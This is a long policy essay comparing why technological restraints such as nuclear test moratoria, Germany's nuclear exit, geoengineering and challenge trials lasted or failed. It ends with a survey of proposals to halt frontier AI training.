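President François Mitterrand suspended French testing in April 1992. From 1993 he shared power with a conservative government. Many of its supporters wanted to resume testing, but French presidents have the final word on nuclear weapons, and he refused. In 1994 he predicted that his successors would not resume testing either. Jacques Chirac won the presidency in May 1995 and announced a final series of tests the next month.

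France conducted six tests in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, despite foreign boycotts of French wine and opposition from most of the French public. Officials said they needed the data for later computer simulations of explosions. Chirac then signed the test-ban treaty, ratified it in 1998 and dismantled the Pacific test sites. By Patashnik's reasoning, this made the restraint much more durable than Mitterrand's, because a president who wanted to test would have to find and build a new site.

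| Moratorium | Regime | Leadership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, 1958–61 | Survived | Khrushchev throughout | He resumed testing |
| American, 1958–61 | Survived | Eisenhower, then Kennedy | Kennedy resumed after the Soviet tests |
| Soviet, 1985–87 | Survived | Gorbachev throughout | He resumed testing |
| Soviet, then Russian, from 1991 | Collapsed | Gorbachev, Yeltsin, then others | Still in force, though American officials dispute Russia's compliance |
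| French, 1992–95 | Survived | Mitterrand, then Chirac | Chirac resumed, then stopped for good |

Only the French moratorium ended because of a change of leader. In both Soviet moratoria that collapsed, the leader who had begun the pause also ended it. Each of these decisions rested with one person. The cases are too few to show that turnover is harmless, but they do show that a moratorium can collapse under the leader who began it.

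### How Congress stopped American tests

The American test moratorium began with a law that President George H. W. Bush opposed. In 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for most nuclear tests. It voted to do so again in 1987 and 1988, but the Senate refused each time. In 1991 the Bush administration announced several more years of tests. The Soviet moratorium that autumn removed a main argument for them, and members of both parties proposed a one-year American halt.

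Senator Mark Hatfield, a Republican who had visited Hiroshima as a naval officer a month after the bombing, led the effort in the Senate with the Democratic leader, George Mitchell. They won over James Exon, a Democrat who was hawkish on defence. The version that became the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment shortened the halt to nine months, but also ended testing after September 1996 and required talks on a treaty. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 26.

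Bush threatened a veto, but the sponsors had attached the amendment to a spending bill that contained money for Texas, his home state, including funds for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator. He signed the bill on 2 October 1992, a month before the presidential election. The sponsors had not changed his mind about the moratorium, but they had made a veto politically harmful to him. Congress cancelled the accelerator a year later, while the moratorium remained in force.

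The law allowed the government to conduct up to 15 tests until September 1996, three of them jointly with Britain. A safety test had to be for adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead, and a reliability test required the president to certify that it was vital to national security. Britain had no test site of its own, so it never had to decide whether to join the halt.

### The laboratories' bargain

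The weapons laboratories had the most to lose from a moratorium. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of American warheads, and Sandia designs the electronics. In the spring of 1993 they asked Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests. O'Leary, a lawyer and former power company executive with no background in weapons, surprised her staff by asking for a debate first.

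Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, attended the meeting as an outside critic. The laboratories wanted to test warheads with an explosive that would be less likely to go off in an accident. In 1966, for example, an American bomber crashed in Spain and scattered plutonium near a village. But the new explosive was heavier, which would have shortened the range of submarine missiles, and the Navy had already rejected it. The laboratories also did not seem to have specific doubts about the reliability of any warhead. Von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, argued that the proposed tests did not meet the conditions in the law.

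The best arguments for testing were political. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had advised governments on weapons for decades, thought the administration would need the laboratory directors' support to get a treaty through the Senate, and would have to allow a few tests to win that support. The directors could have appealed to the White House or Congress, but President Bill Clinton and the Democratic majorities in Congress favoured a treaty. Von Hippel recalls that Sandia's director, Al Narath, told O'Leary the laboratories could accept a halt if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing.

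Von Hippel recalled the offer 26 years later, and he had argued for the outcome it produced. Weapons spending fell from the end of the Cold War until 1995, which fits his account. The offer also fits Jacobs's finding that organised groups accept a costly policy when their other options are poor.

The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all opposed O'Leary's conclusion that the country could do without the tests, but Clinton accepted it. He announced in July 1993 that existing warheads were safe and reliable, and that American tests would encourage other countries to resume testing. He said that if another country broke the moratorium, he would prepare to test and ask Congress for approval.

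### What stockpile stewardship does and costs

The United States replaced nuclear testing with science-based stockpile stewardship, a programme for assessing warheads without detonating them. Scientists take warheads apart and inspect the ageing pieces. They also compress plutonium with chemical explosives in "subcritical" experiments, which produce no self-sustaining chain reaction. They simulate full explosions on supercomputers and check the simulations against those experiments and data from the 1,054 American tests. The United States had conducted 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Neither the American moratorium nor the test-ban treaty forbids these experiments.

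The White House guaranteed the weapons programme at least 3.6 billion dollars a year, roughly 8 billion in today's money, and gave the laboratories wide freedom in spending it. Their most expensive purchase was Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which cost 3.5 billion dollars. It fires 192 lasers at a pellet of frozen hydrogen to make the atoms fuse, as they do in a thermonuclear weapon. Some officials had thought Livermore unnecessary after the Cold War, and the project helped keep the laboratory open.

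Von Hippel noted in 2019 that the National Ignition Facility had failed in its main aim, to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in. It succeeded on 5 December 2022, when about 2 megajoules of laser light produced about 3 megajoules of fusion energy. The lasers drew far more than that from the grid, but the result gave the laboratories a new way to study fusion conditions without a nuclear test. The result cannot explain why the moratorium lasted, because the laboratories had been judging their weapons reliable for more than two decades without it.

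Every year the directors of the three laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, assess the stockpile for the president and Congress. The directors have a conflict of interest, since the programme pays their staff to maintain the weapons without tests. However, reporting a serious fault might bring a director more money as well as a test, so they also have an incentive to report one. Outside reviewers have also checked the work. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that a permanent ban would limit rivals' weapons much more than secret tests of very low yield could improve them.

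Like the investments that Patashnik describes in airlines, the laboratories' new facilities gave a powerful group a stake in the new arrangement. The bargain also became expensive. Von Hippel calculates that by 2019 the United States was spending more on warheads than it had during the Cold War, even though it had about 80% fewer in service. He attributes only some of the increase to stewardship, and suspects waste in the agency that runs it and perhaps in the for-profit companies that manage the laboratories.

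The money may now do less to protect the moratorium. Defense Daily reports that a House committee has voted to authorise 32.8 billion dollars in fiscal 2027 for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the laboratories, up from 26 billion the year before. These totals cover more than the weapons programme, so they are not comparable with the 3.6 billion dollars, but they suggest that the laboratories would have plenty of money even if the country resumed testing, which would give them less reason to accept the moratorium.

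### A ban with its own exit

The 1992 law was weaker than it looked because it forbade American underground tests after 30 September 1996 only until a foreign state tested after that date, "at which time the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted". On a plain reading, India's tests in May 1998 ended the legal ban after about nineteen months. Pakistan tested within weeks of India, and North Korea later tested six times.

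An ordinary repeal would have needed the approval of both houses of Congress and the president, or enough votes in Congress to override a veto. Under the foreign-test clause, a nuclear test by another country could end the ban without action by Congress or the president. The clause probably helped the sponsors win votes in 1992, because it addressed the fear that the United States would be left as the only country not testing.

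The United States had already declined to resume testing when a rival tested. In September 1993, American satellites detected China's preparations for a test, which took place on 5 October, three months after Clinton had warned that the United States might resume testing if another country tested. Von Hippel, by then a White House adviser, urged the administration not to do so. He argued that if the United States tested, Russia would too, and governments would be less likely to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons and was up for renewal in 1995. China conducted eight tests between then and July 1996, while the United States, Russia and Britain conducted none. In 1998, Clinton responded to the Indian and Pakistani tests with sanctions.

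American restraint has been more unilateral in practice than in law. Most of the countries that tested after 1992 had far less test data than the United States and posed little immediate threat to its lead. The United States would have found it harder not to respond if Russia had tested.

### A treaty with too many veto players

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was meant to replace these voluntary halts with a legal one. Negotiators worked in Geneva at a conference that could act only by consensus. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) reports that the talks ended in August 1996 without agreement. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and the treaty opened for signature in September.

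The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when all 44 countries named in it have ratified it, and nine of them are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023. The treaty is therefore not in force, although 179 countries had ratified it by September 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

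The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting present. Even with all hundred senators voting, approval would have needed 67 votes, one fewer than the testing halt had received in 1992. Republicans had won control of Congress in 1994, and nearly all Republican senators voted against the treaty. Senator Jon Kyl had quietly collected promises to oppose it, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, then allowed too little debate for its supporters to rally the public.

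Opponents argued that other countries would cheat and that the United States would lose by complying. They also doubted that stewardship would work, and the laboratory directors, testifying that month, would not guarantee that it could replace tests indefinitely. Drell had warned in 1993 that the directors' support would matter. Funding stewardship had persuaded them to accept a moratorium but not to advocate a permanent ban.

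The 1992 amendment also allowed up to 15 more tests and would lapse if another country tested, whereas the treaty had no end date, though a country could withdraw in an emergency. Some senators could accept a conditional pause but not an open-ended ban. The two-thirds rule would have made the treaty very hard for later politicians to undo, but it also blocked the treaty's adoption.

Countries that have signed but not ratified the test-ban treaty still have obligations under it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed in 2016 that any test would "defeat the object or purpose" of the test-ban treaty. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remains a signatory, and Russian officials say it will not test unless the United States does.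 Vladimir Putin was president both when Russia ratified and when it withdrew, so this was another reversal without a change of leader.

### Trump's order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025, President Donald Trump threatened to resume nuclear testing, announcing on social media an order to the Department of War. The process would "begin immediately", he wrote in the post, which Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025) quotes. Days earlier, Putin had announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but these tested delivery systems and involved no nuclear explosion.

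Officials have given conflicting explanations of Trump's order to resume nuclear testing. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said on 2 November that the tests would not be nuclear explosions, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 42*. He meant subcritical experiments, which the United States was already conducting. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told a UN disarmament meeting that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that did release nuclear energy. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) traces such suspicions about China to a congressional committee report from the 1990s.

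The dispute is partly about definitions. The treaty bans any nuclear explosion, which the United States, Britain and France take to include every self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. According to a National Academies report cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russia and China may think the treaty allows very small ones, called hydronuclear tests. The Arms Control Association maintains that all five powers share the strict reading. If the American accusations are true, the global moratorium may already have failed for very small tests, though it has held for larger ones.

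A very small nuclear test is hard to detect, particularly inside a large underground cavity that muffles the shock, a method called decoupling. In September 2026 the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to recognise low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with the allegations against China.

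### What has kept the United States from testing

If the statute no longer forbids tests, the simplest explanation for the moratorium is that each president has chosen to keep it. It has lasted through six changes of party in the White House. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but did not test, and Trump's first administration reaffirmed the moratorium in 2018. But a president can easily end such a policy alone, as Chirac did in France, so American presidents must have had reasons to keep it.

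The laboratories' yearly assessments are one reason the US moratorium has lasted, since a president who wants to test cannot say that the weapons need it. Since the October order, the NNSA and Strategic Command have both said they see no technical or military need for testing (Kimball, 2026, *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*). Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, thinks very small tests would add some information but that stewardship does not need them (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). These judgements matter much less when the argument for testing is not technical. When Trump officials discussed a test in 2020, some supporters thought it would help in arms talks with Russia and China, and in 2025 the president wanted equality with other countries.

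The time needed to prepare a test also protects the moratorium. The official aim is to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of an order. Complying with safety and environmental rules takes more of that time than the technical work, although a president can waive the rules by declaring an emergency. The NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since fiscal 2010. A president who considers testing late in a four-year term, as happened in 2020, may leave office before a fully prepared test is possible. Trump gave the 2025 order nine months into his second term, so a 36-month preparation would end in October 2028, just before the next presidential election. Kimball reports that an internal NNSA plan from February 2026 aims to carry out the directive before the end of 2028.

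The strongest reason to keep the moratorium is probably how rivals would respond if it ended. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and other experts think American tests would help Russia and China catch up. Hecker notes that both countries have worse computers as well as less test data. Putin has said that Russia would respond in kind. This reason appeals to both supporters and opponents of arms control, and it explains why presidents who disliked the treaty kept the moratorium. It also explains why France and China, which had less data, each insisted on a last series of tests before they stopped. Some former Trump officials argue instead that the United States must test new weapons to stay ahead of Russia and China combined. The case for restraint also weakens if rivals are gaining useful information from secret tests.

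General trust in government seems to have little to do with whether the US moratorium lasts, as expected from the earlier discussion of trust. American trust in the federal government rose above half after the attacks of September 2001 and has since fallen to about a fifth, and the moratorium continued throughout. Support for the policy itself is high, with 75% of Americans backing the global moratorium in a 2024 University of Maryland survey cited by the Arms Control Association. A president therefore has little to gain from testing, but most people do not think about the issue often enough for it to decide their votes.

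Opposition is stronger in Nevada, where the government conducted 928 nuclear tests. In *Member Day Testimony Before the House Armed Services Committee*, Titus (2026) reminded colleagues that people in Las Vegas, about 100 miles from the test site, used to see the mushroom clouds. In 1990 Congress created a programme to compensate some of the people whose health the tests may have harmed. Like Kazakhs in 1989, the state's politicians therefore have a reason to oppose testing that most of the country lacks. They cannot stop a president on their own, but they can delay preparations and bring the matter before Congress, which controls the money.

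Accounts conflict on what Congress has done since the order. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the defence act for fiscal 2026 repeated the old clause on foreign tests and would therefore let the Pentagon resume testing. Titus, in *Rep. Titus Statement on Passage of the FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*, said that the act contained parts of her bill to prevent a resumption. The clause's effect depends largely on the date from which it counts foreign tests. If that date is still September 1996, the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests have already lifted the ban.

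In June 2026 another Nevada representative proposed a much stricter rule in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Horsford, 2026). The United States could test only if a foreign state tested after the rule became law, or if the laboratory directors and the other officials who assess the stockpile all agreed that there was a technical need. In either case, the president would have to give Congress 180 days' notice, and Congress would have to pass a law approving the test with the support of two-thirds of all senators, so 34 senators could block any test. The proposal would restore the veto players that the 1992 clause had removed, but a later Congress could repeal the rule by ordinary majorities if the president agreed.

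The Trump administration has said it will not ask the Senate to approve the treaty (Kimball, 2025). However, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the administration had begun discussing such visits with China. In 2023, Hruby suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other's experts bring radiation detectors to subcritical experiments. Such an arrangement could show whether China's experiments stay below the American threshold, and would not need the Senate's consent.

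## How well the three conditions explain the record

If public trust, social insurance and political stability explain why some restraints last, they should be present where restraint lasted and missing where it ended. John Stuart Mill described this kind of comparison in 1843. His method of agreement identifies what all the successes share, and his method of difference compares a success with a failure that resembles it in most other ways.

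The table below splits nuclear testing into the pause that collapsed in 1961 and the one that began in the early 1990s. Social insurance counts as absent where it played no visible part, even in countries with generous benefits. "Low cost at home" means residents lost little after counting what they gained from the restraint.

| Condition | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Nuclear tests, since early 1990s | European GM crops | Recombinant DNA | Ozone phase-out |
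|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trust | Strong in the United States | Weak: low for most of the period | Weak: BSE had damaged it | Weak at first, then growing | Weak in government, stronger in scientists |
| Social insurance | Absent: few jobs at stake | Absent: few jobs at stake | Absent: few jobs at stake | Absent: scientists kept their salaries | Absent: few jobs at stake |
| Targeted compensation | Absent: no lasting deal with the laboratories | Strong: money for stewardship | Weak: GM feed exempt, nothing for seed firms | Absent | Strong: free allowances, Multilateral Fund |
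| Policy durability | Absent: one leader could end it | Weak: a president can order tests, but they take years | Strong: approval needs a large majority | Weak: the NIH could revise its rules | Strong: treaty and statute |
| Low cost at home | Absent: new warheads still in development | Strong: old designs already tested | Strong: under 2 euros a person a year | Weak: small overall, rising for researchers | Strong: benefits far above costs |
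| Substitutes | Absent | Strong: simulation and subcritical experiments | Strong: ordinary seed | Weak: safer bacteria for some work | Strong, but only after the treaty |
| Reciprocity | Strong until 1961 | Strong: Russia and Britain stopped too | Absent: the Americas kept planting | Weak: Europe soon allowed more | Strong: treaty and trade rules |
| Outcome | Collapsed | Holding for full-scale tests | Lasted | Officials relaxed it | Lasted |

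### What the lasting restraints share

All three restraints that lasted had low costs, a substitute and some targeted compensation, and all of these conditions were weak or absent in the two that ended. Policy durability separates the two groups almost as well, but the American test moratorium has lasted even though a president could end it. Reciprocity does not separate them. The three nuclear powers all paused testing in 1958, but the pause failed, while European governments kept GM crops out of their fields even as American farmers planted them.

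The two test moratoria make the best comparison, because the technology and the main countries were the same. By the mid-1990s the American laboratories had another way to check warheads and the money to use it, which they had lacked in 1958. However, the Cold War had also ended, so the United States gave up less by not testing. The French case gives some support to the substitute explanation, since France stopped for good only after collecting data for simulations.

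The three conditions are hard to tell apart, since a substitute lowers the cost of restraint and compensation moves it to taxpayers. Some of the marks in the table are also debatable. Recombinant DNA research lost two or three years at most, which could make it a case of low-cost restraint that ended. But officials relaxed those rules because the danger looked smaller, so 1961 is still the only collapse in the table.

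Social insurance was absent in all four cases, so it cannot explain the differences between them. None of these restraints put many people out of work, so the cases give no evidence about restraints that threaten the wages of hundreds of thousands of people, where social insurance might still help. Coal closures did put many people out of work, and the payments that governments negotiated for them were targeted at miners and companies.

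Trust in government was strongest during the first pause, the case that collapsed. About three-quarters of Americans trusted their government in 1958, far more than do now. The pause failed because of a decision in Moscow, so American trust had little chance to affect the outcome. In Europe, distrust of regulators made ministers unwilling to approve new crops. Surveys suggest that trust matters most when people can see what they lose from a policy, and few voters saw any loss in the cases where restraint lasted.

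Instability helped start the Russian moratorium by weakening its opponents in the military. Turnover can therefore help or harm a restraint, depending on whether its supporters or its opponents lose power.

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's exit from nuclear power is a useful test of the pattern because governments changed their minds about it twice and its cost became obvious just before the end. In April 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens banned new reactors and capped how much electricity each existing one could generate, which was equivalent to an average life of 32 years, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a history by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste.

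The Christian Democrats opposed the nuclear exit but could not undo it while they governed with the Social Democrats from 2005 to 2009. In December 2010, governing with the pro-nuclear Free Democrats, they extended the reactors' lives. BASE concludes that the 2002 decision lacked "a sustainable political consensus".

The extension lasted about three months. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three days later Angela Merkel's government announced a three-month moratorium and took the oldest German reactors off the grid. An ethics commission then advised that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June the Bundestag, the German parliament, voted 513 to 79 for the exit. The law cancelled the extension, and eight reactors never restarted.

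The technology was the same in 2002 and 2011, but in 2011 the main government and opposition parties both voted for the exit. The 2002 exit lost its central provision after the first election that gave its opponents full control. The 2011 exit has survived every election since, including those that changed the governing coalition in 2013, 2021 and 2025.

Compensation came too late to explain how Germany sustained its nuclear phaseout. The utilities sued, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the 2011 phaseout law had violated some of their property rights. The government offered up to 1 billion euros in 2018, but the court found the offer inadequate in 2020. That ruling left the phaseout and its timetable unchanged, as Clean Energy Wire notes. In 2021 four companies agreed to drop their cases for about 2.4 billion euros, of which the Swedish utility Vattenfall received 1.425 billion,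 according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. Because the lawsuits could win the companies money but not reopen their plants, the government was able to sustain the phaseout for a decade before settling.

The exit was also expensive. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, put its cost to society at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, or roughly 36 to 96 euros per resident. Most of that is the value of lives lost to pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power. An earlier version of the research found that higher electricity prices raised most producers' profits at consumers' expense, and that the public knew little about the harm from air pollution, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. Because a family cannot tell whether pollution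 from a coal plant caused a relative's heart attack, no one was in a position to complain about the largest cost.

Energy prices became a pressing concern in Germany after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The government let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023, three and a half months past their planned closure, but allowed them no new fuel. About two-thirds of Germans opposed the shutdown in a poll that spring, according to *German chancellor*, an article on the Czech energy site oEnergetice.cz. The reactors still closed, but they supplied only about 5% of Germany's electricity by then, so the decision was easier than it would have been in 2011, when nuclear power had recently supplied a quarter.

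Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat who became chancellor in 2025, said in March 2026 that he regretted the nuclear exit but that it could not be reversed, according to DW. His Social Democratic environment minister defended the 2011 agreement the same day in the German Environment Ministry's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026).

In June a group of former plant managers told the government that restarting the reactors was technically feasible. They conceded in their letter that the plants' operators have no interest in doing so under current rules (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). According to a pro-nuclear report they cite, up to 14 reactors could run again if dismantling stops in January 2027. The exit becomes harder to reverse as crews take the reactors apart, much as France's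 end to nuclear testing did after Chirac dismantled the Pacific sites.

### Geoengineering and challenge trials

Restraint on cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere has held without a general law against it. The benefits to the world might run to trillions of dollars, but *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that a large country acting alone would gain only about 10 billion dollars a year. A coastal city could build sea defences for the same cost as spraying or less, and an oil company would risk a backlash for a marginal gain. This fits the pattern because each actor able to proceed had only a modest incentive and had an alternative.

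The restraint also reinforces itself. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, funding agencies tend to follow their advice, and governments are then reluctant to use a method that nobody has tested outdoors. But the views of a small profession can shift quickly. Researchers published one or two papers a year on the subject until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, wrote in favour of studying it. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year.

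A start-up called Make Sunsets ignored the norm and began launching balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. The amounts were tiny, and Mexico announced a ban the following January. The Carnegie Endowment said in 2025 that interest in geoengineering was growing as the climate worsened. No government has yet badly wanted to proceed with it, so the restraint has not faced a hard test.

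Human challenge trials fit the pattern less well. After scandals over medical research, Congress passed a law in 1974 that created institutional review boards to approve experiments on people. The boards have allowed challenge trials for dozens of diseases, but the only one for covid began after regulators had approved several vaccines.

The vaccine study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that trials ready by July 2020 would have brought vaccines two months sooner. If the pandemic's American losses fell evenly over 25 months, this would have saved $0.8 to $1.8 trillion and 90,000 to 110,000 lives. Comparing death rates before and after the vaccines gives only about 20,000 lives saved. These figures all assume that factories could have supplied the doses in time.

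Even the lower figure is a large loss. Nobody compensated the people who bore it, and there was no equally fast substitute. More than 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered to take part in covid trials. Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, although AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that their vaccines were less effective.

The caution survived because review boards, like other regulators, had little to gain by approving a risky trial. They do not have to justify a refusal, and researchers cannot appeal. The pattern therefore needs correcting, because what matters is how much the restraint harms whoever can end it, which may be far less than it harms the country.

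AI Impacts' researchers disagree about how strongly the vaccine makers were tempted. According to its case study, Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions more from a two-month lead. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, doubts that either company could have captured that gain, and regards uncertainty over who would have profited as the main weakness of all three case studies.

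### How far public pressure explains the record

Public pressure helps explain the origins of many of these restraints. American shoppers abandoned CFC sprays before the ban, and European governments stopped approving GM crops after supermarkets pulled back from GM food. Merkel reversed her nuclear policy during a series of state elections in which the anti-nuclear Greens were gaining.

Pressure works fastest when a small body can stop a project alone. Early in 2021, Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, objected to a Harvard plan to fly a research balloon over northern Sweden. The flight would have tested equipment for a geoengineering experiment without releasing any particles. Harvard's advisory committee postponed the flight within weeks, and it never took place.

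Protesters can easily get too much credit, however. More than 50 organisations demanded the end of SPICE, a British geoengineering test, and its team cancelled it in 2012, but the lead scientist attributed the cancellation to a conflict of interest over a patent application. To measure a protest's effect, a historian would need to know how likely the same decision was without it. After Fukushima, Merkel might have closed the oldest reactors even if nobody had marched.

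Pressure explains less about why restraint lasts. Germany's nuclear exit went ahead in 2023 against majority opinion, and most Americans rarely think about nuclear testing. Memory of past events may partly replace the protest that was there at the start. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa cannot tell how much such events shaped opinion and how much they are simply useful in an argument.

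### The cases nobody remembers

Famous restraints are a poor sample of all restraints. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay covers many more cases, including some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. The United States never built a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas thinks even this list understates how common restraint is, because abandoned technologies leave few records.

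Many technologies in the same survey stalled for reasons that had little to do with danger. For centuries English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In other cases, Maas attributes the decision to infighting, diplomatic haggling or political instability. A count of unbuilt technologies therefore includes accidents as well as deliberate restraint.

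Brief pauses that failed may be just as hard to find. AI Impacts looks for temptations that someone resisted, so its collection cannot be used to check whether the same conditions were present when governments gave in. If four out of five restraints had a good substitute, whether or not they lasted, then any three lasting cases would all have one about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), even if substitutes made no difference.

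With seven conditions and only five outcomes, some matches can also arise by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each condition was present in each case, any one condition would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes, and the chance that at least one of the seven did so would be about one in five. Three matches are much less likely, but these three conditions overlap, and anyone who marks such a table already knows the outcomes, which could bias the marking.

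### Does restraint last only where it is cheap?

A sceptic can explain most of the record without trust, insurance or stability by arguing that governments kept the restraints that required little sacrifice and dropped the others. The long exemptions for methyl bromide, which had no cheap replacement, fit this view. Even advocates of restraint accept part of this argument. *Muddling Along* acknowledges that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty against them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, says that comparable cases often involved technologies with "modest short-term benefits".

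The sceptic's claim that restraint lasts only when it is cheap is hard to refute if "cheap" means cheap enough for those in charge, because any restraint that lasts will then count as cheap. To test the claim, someone has to judge the cost before the outcome is known. Judged that way, the ozone phase-out counts against the claim, because DuPont had expected the alternatives to be expensive and slow to develop.

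The best reply is that governments can make restraint cheaper, as they did by giving companies a reason to develop CFC substitutes and by paying for stockpile stewardship. Policy durability therefore matters more than it appears to in the table, because it works partly by lowering the cost of restraint.

Restraint can also last when it does a country serious harm. According to AI Impacts, no American nuclear plant started after 1978 was completed until 2023. Officials in 1973 had expected nuclear power to supply more than half the country's electricity by 2000, but it supplied about a fifth. Ordinary regulation and public opposition held it back without a police state. Korzekwa estimates that blocking nuclear power has caused thousands of deaths a year in some countries, as well as financial losses.

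The sceptic can answer that these losses were spread thinly and mostly out of sight. Germany came closest to a harder test in 2022, but by then only three reactors were still running and their owners had prepared to close them. No government in these cases kept a restraint for decades while voters could see large losses, no substitute existed and a rival was pulling ahead.

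## What restraint on frontier AI would cost at home

Supporters of a long halt on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, may be asking governments to accept large losses without a good substitute while a rival moves ahead. The size of the losses would depend on which activities stop. Developers train a model by using tens of thousands of specialised chips to adjust it on huge amounts of data. They then run it to answer people's requests, which is called inference. Most proposals would stop some training but allow inference to continue.

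### What the proposals would stop

The simplest proposal is a national halt of a few months. A 2023 open letter called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes the letter in a draft bill. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, now wants an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centres and sales of powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

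Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would go further. Their bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office), would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, so it might cover some models already on sale. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill has not moved since reaching a Senate committee in September, but that Sanders will bring it back in January.

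A treaty could limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. In Barnett's version, governments would also move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing models. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) works out how such a treaty might end.

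Britain's proposal is the mildest. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, his office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Companies could presumably keep training larger models if they met those duties.

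| Proposal | What would stop | Duration | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short national halt, as in the 2023 letter | Training above a set capability | At least six months | The calendar, unless the government extended it |
| Treaty with a computing limit, in Finke's version | Training above the limit | Five years, with an optional two more | Agreement on conditions for safe development, or failure to agree on an extension |
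| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI development, and superintelligence for good | Open-ended | For the pause, a working regulator with rules and model reviews |
| Manchester Compact | No general halt | Standing principles | No end date proposed |

The conditions for ending a halt affect how companies respond to it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, members of Congress who disliked AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the new regulator, much as American embryo research stayed blocked after its ethics board lapsed in 1980. Developers might otherwise resist a regulator, but this arrangement would give them a reason to want one set up quickly.

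Finke warns that if a treaty had a fixed end date, developers who expected it to lapse could spend its last years preparing for a burst of training, and lobbyists would focus on the renewal decision. None of the eight sets of agreements Finke examined, including those on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, specified what would make the whole treaty unnecessary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a halt with no end date, lasting until researchers have "justified confidence" that they can proceed safely, which could take decades.

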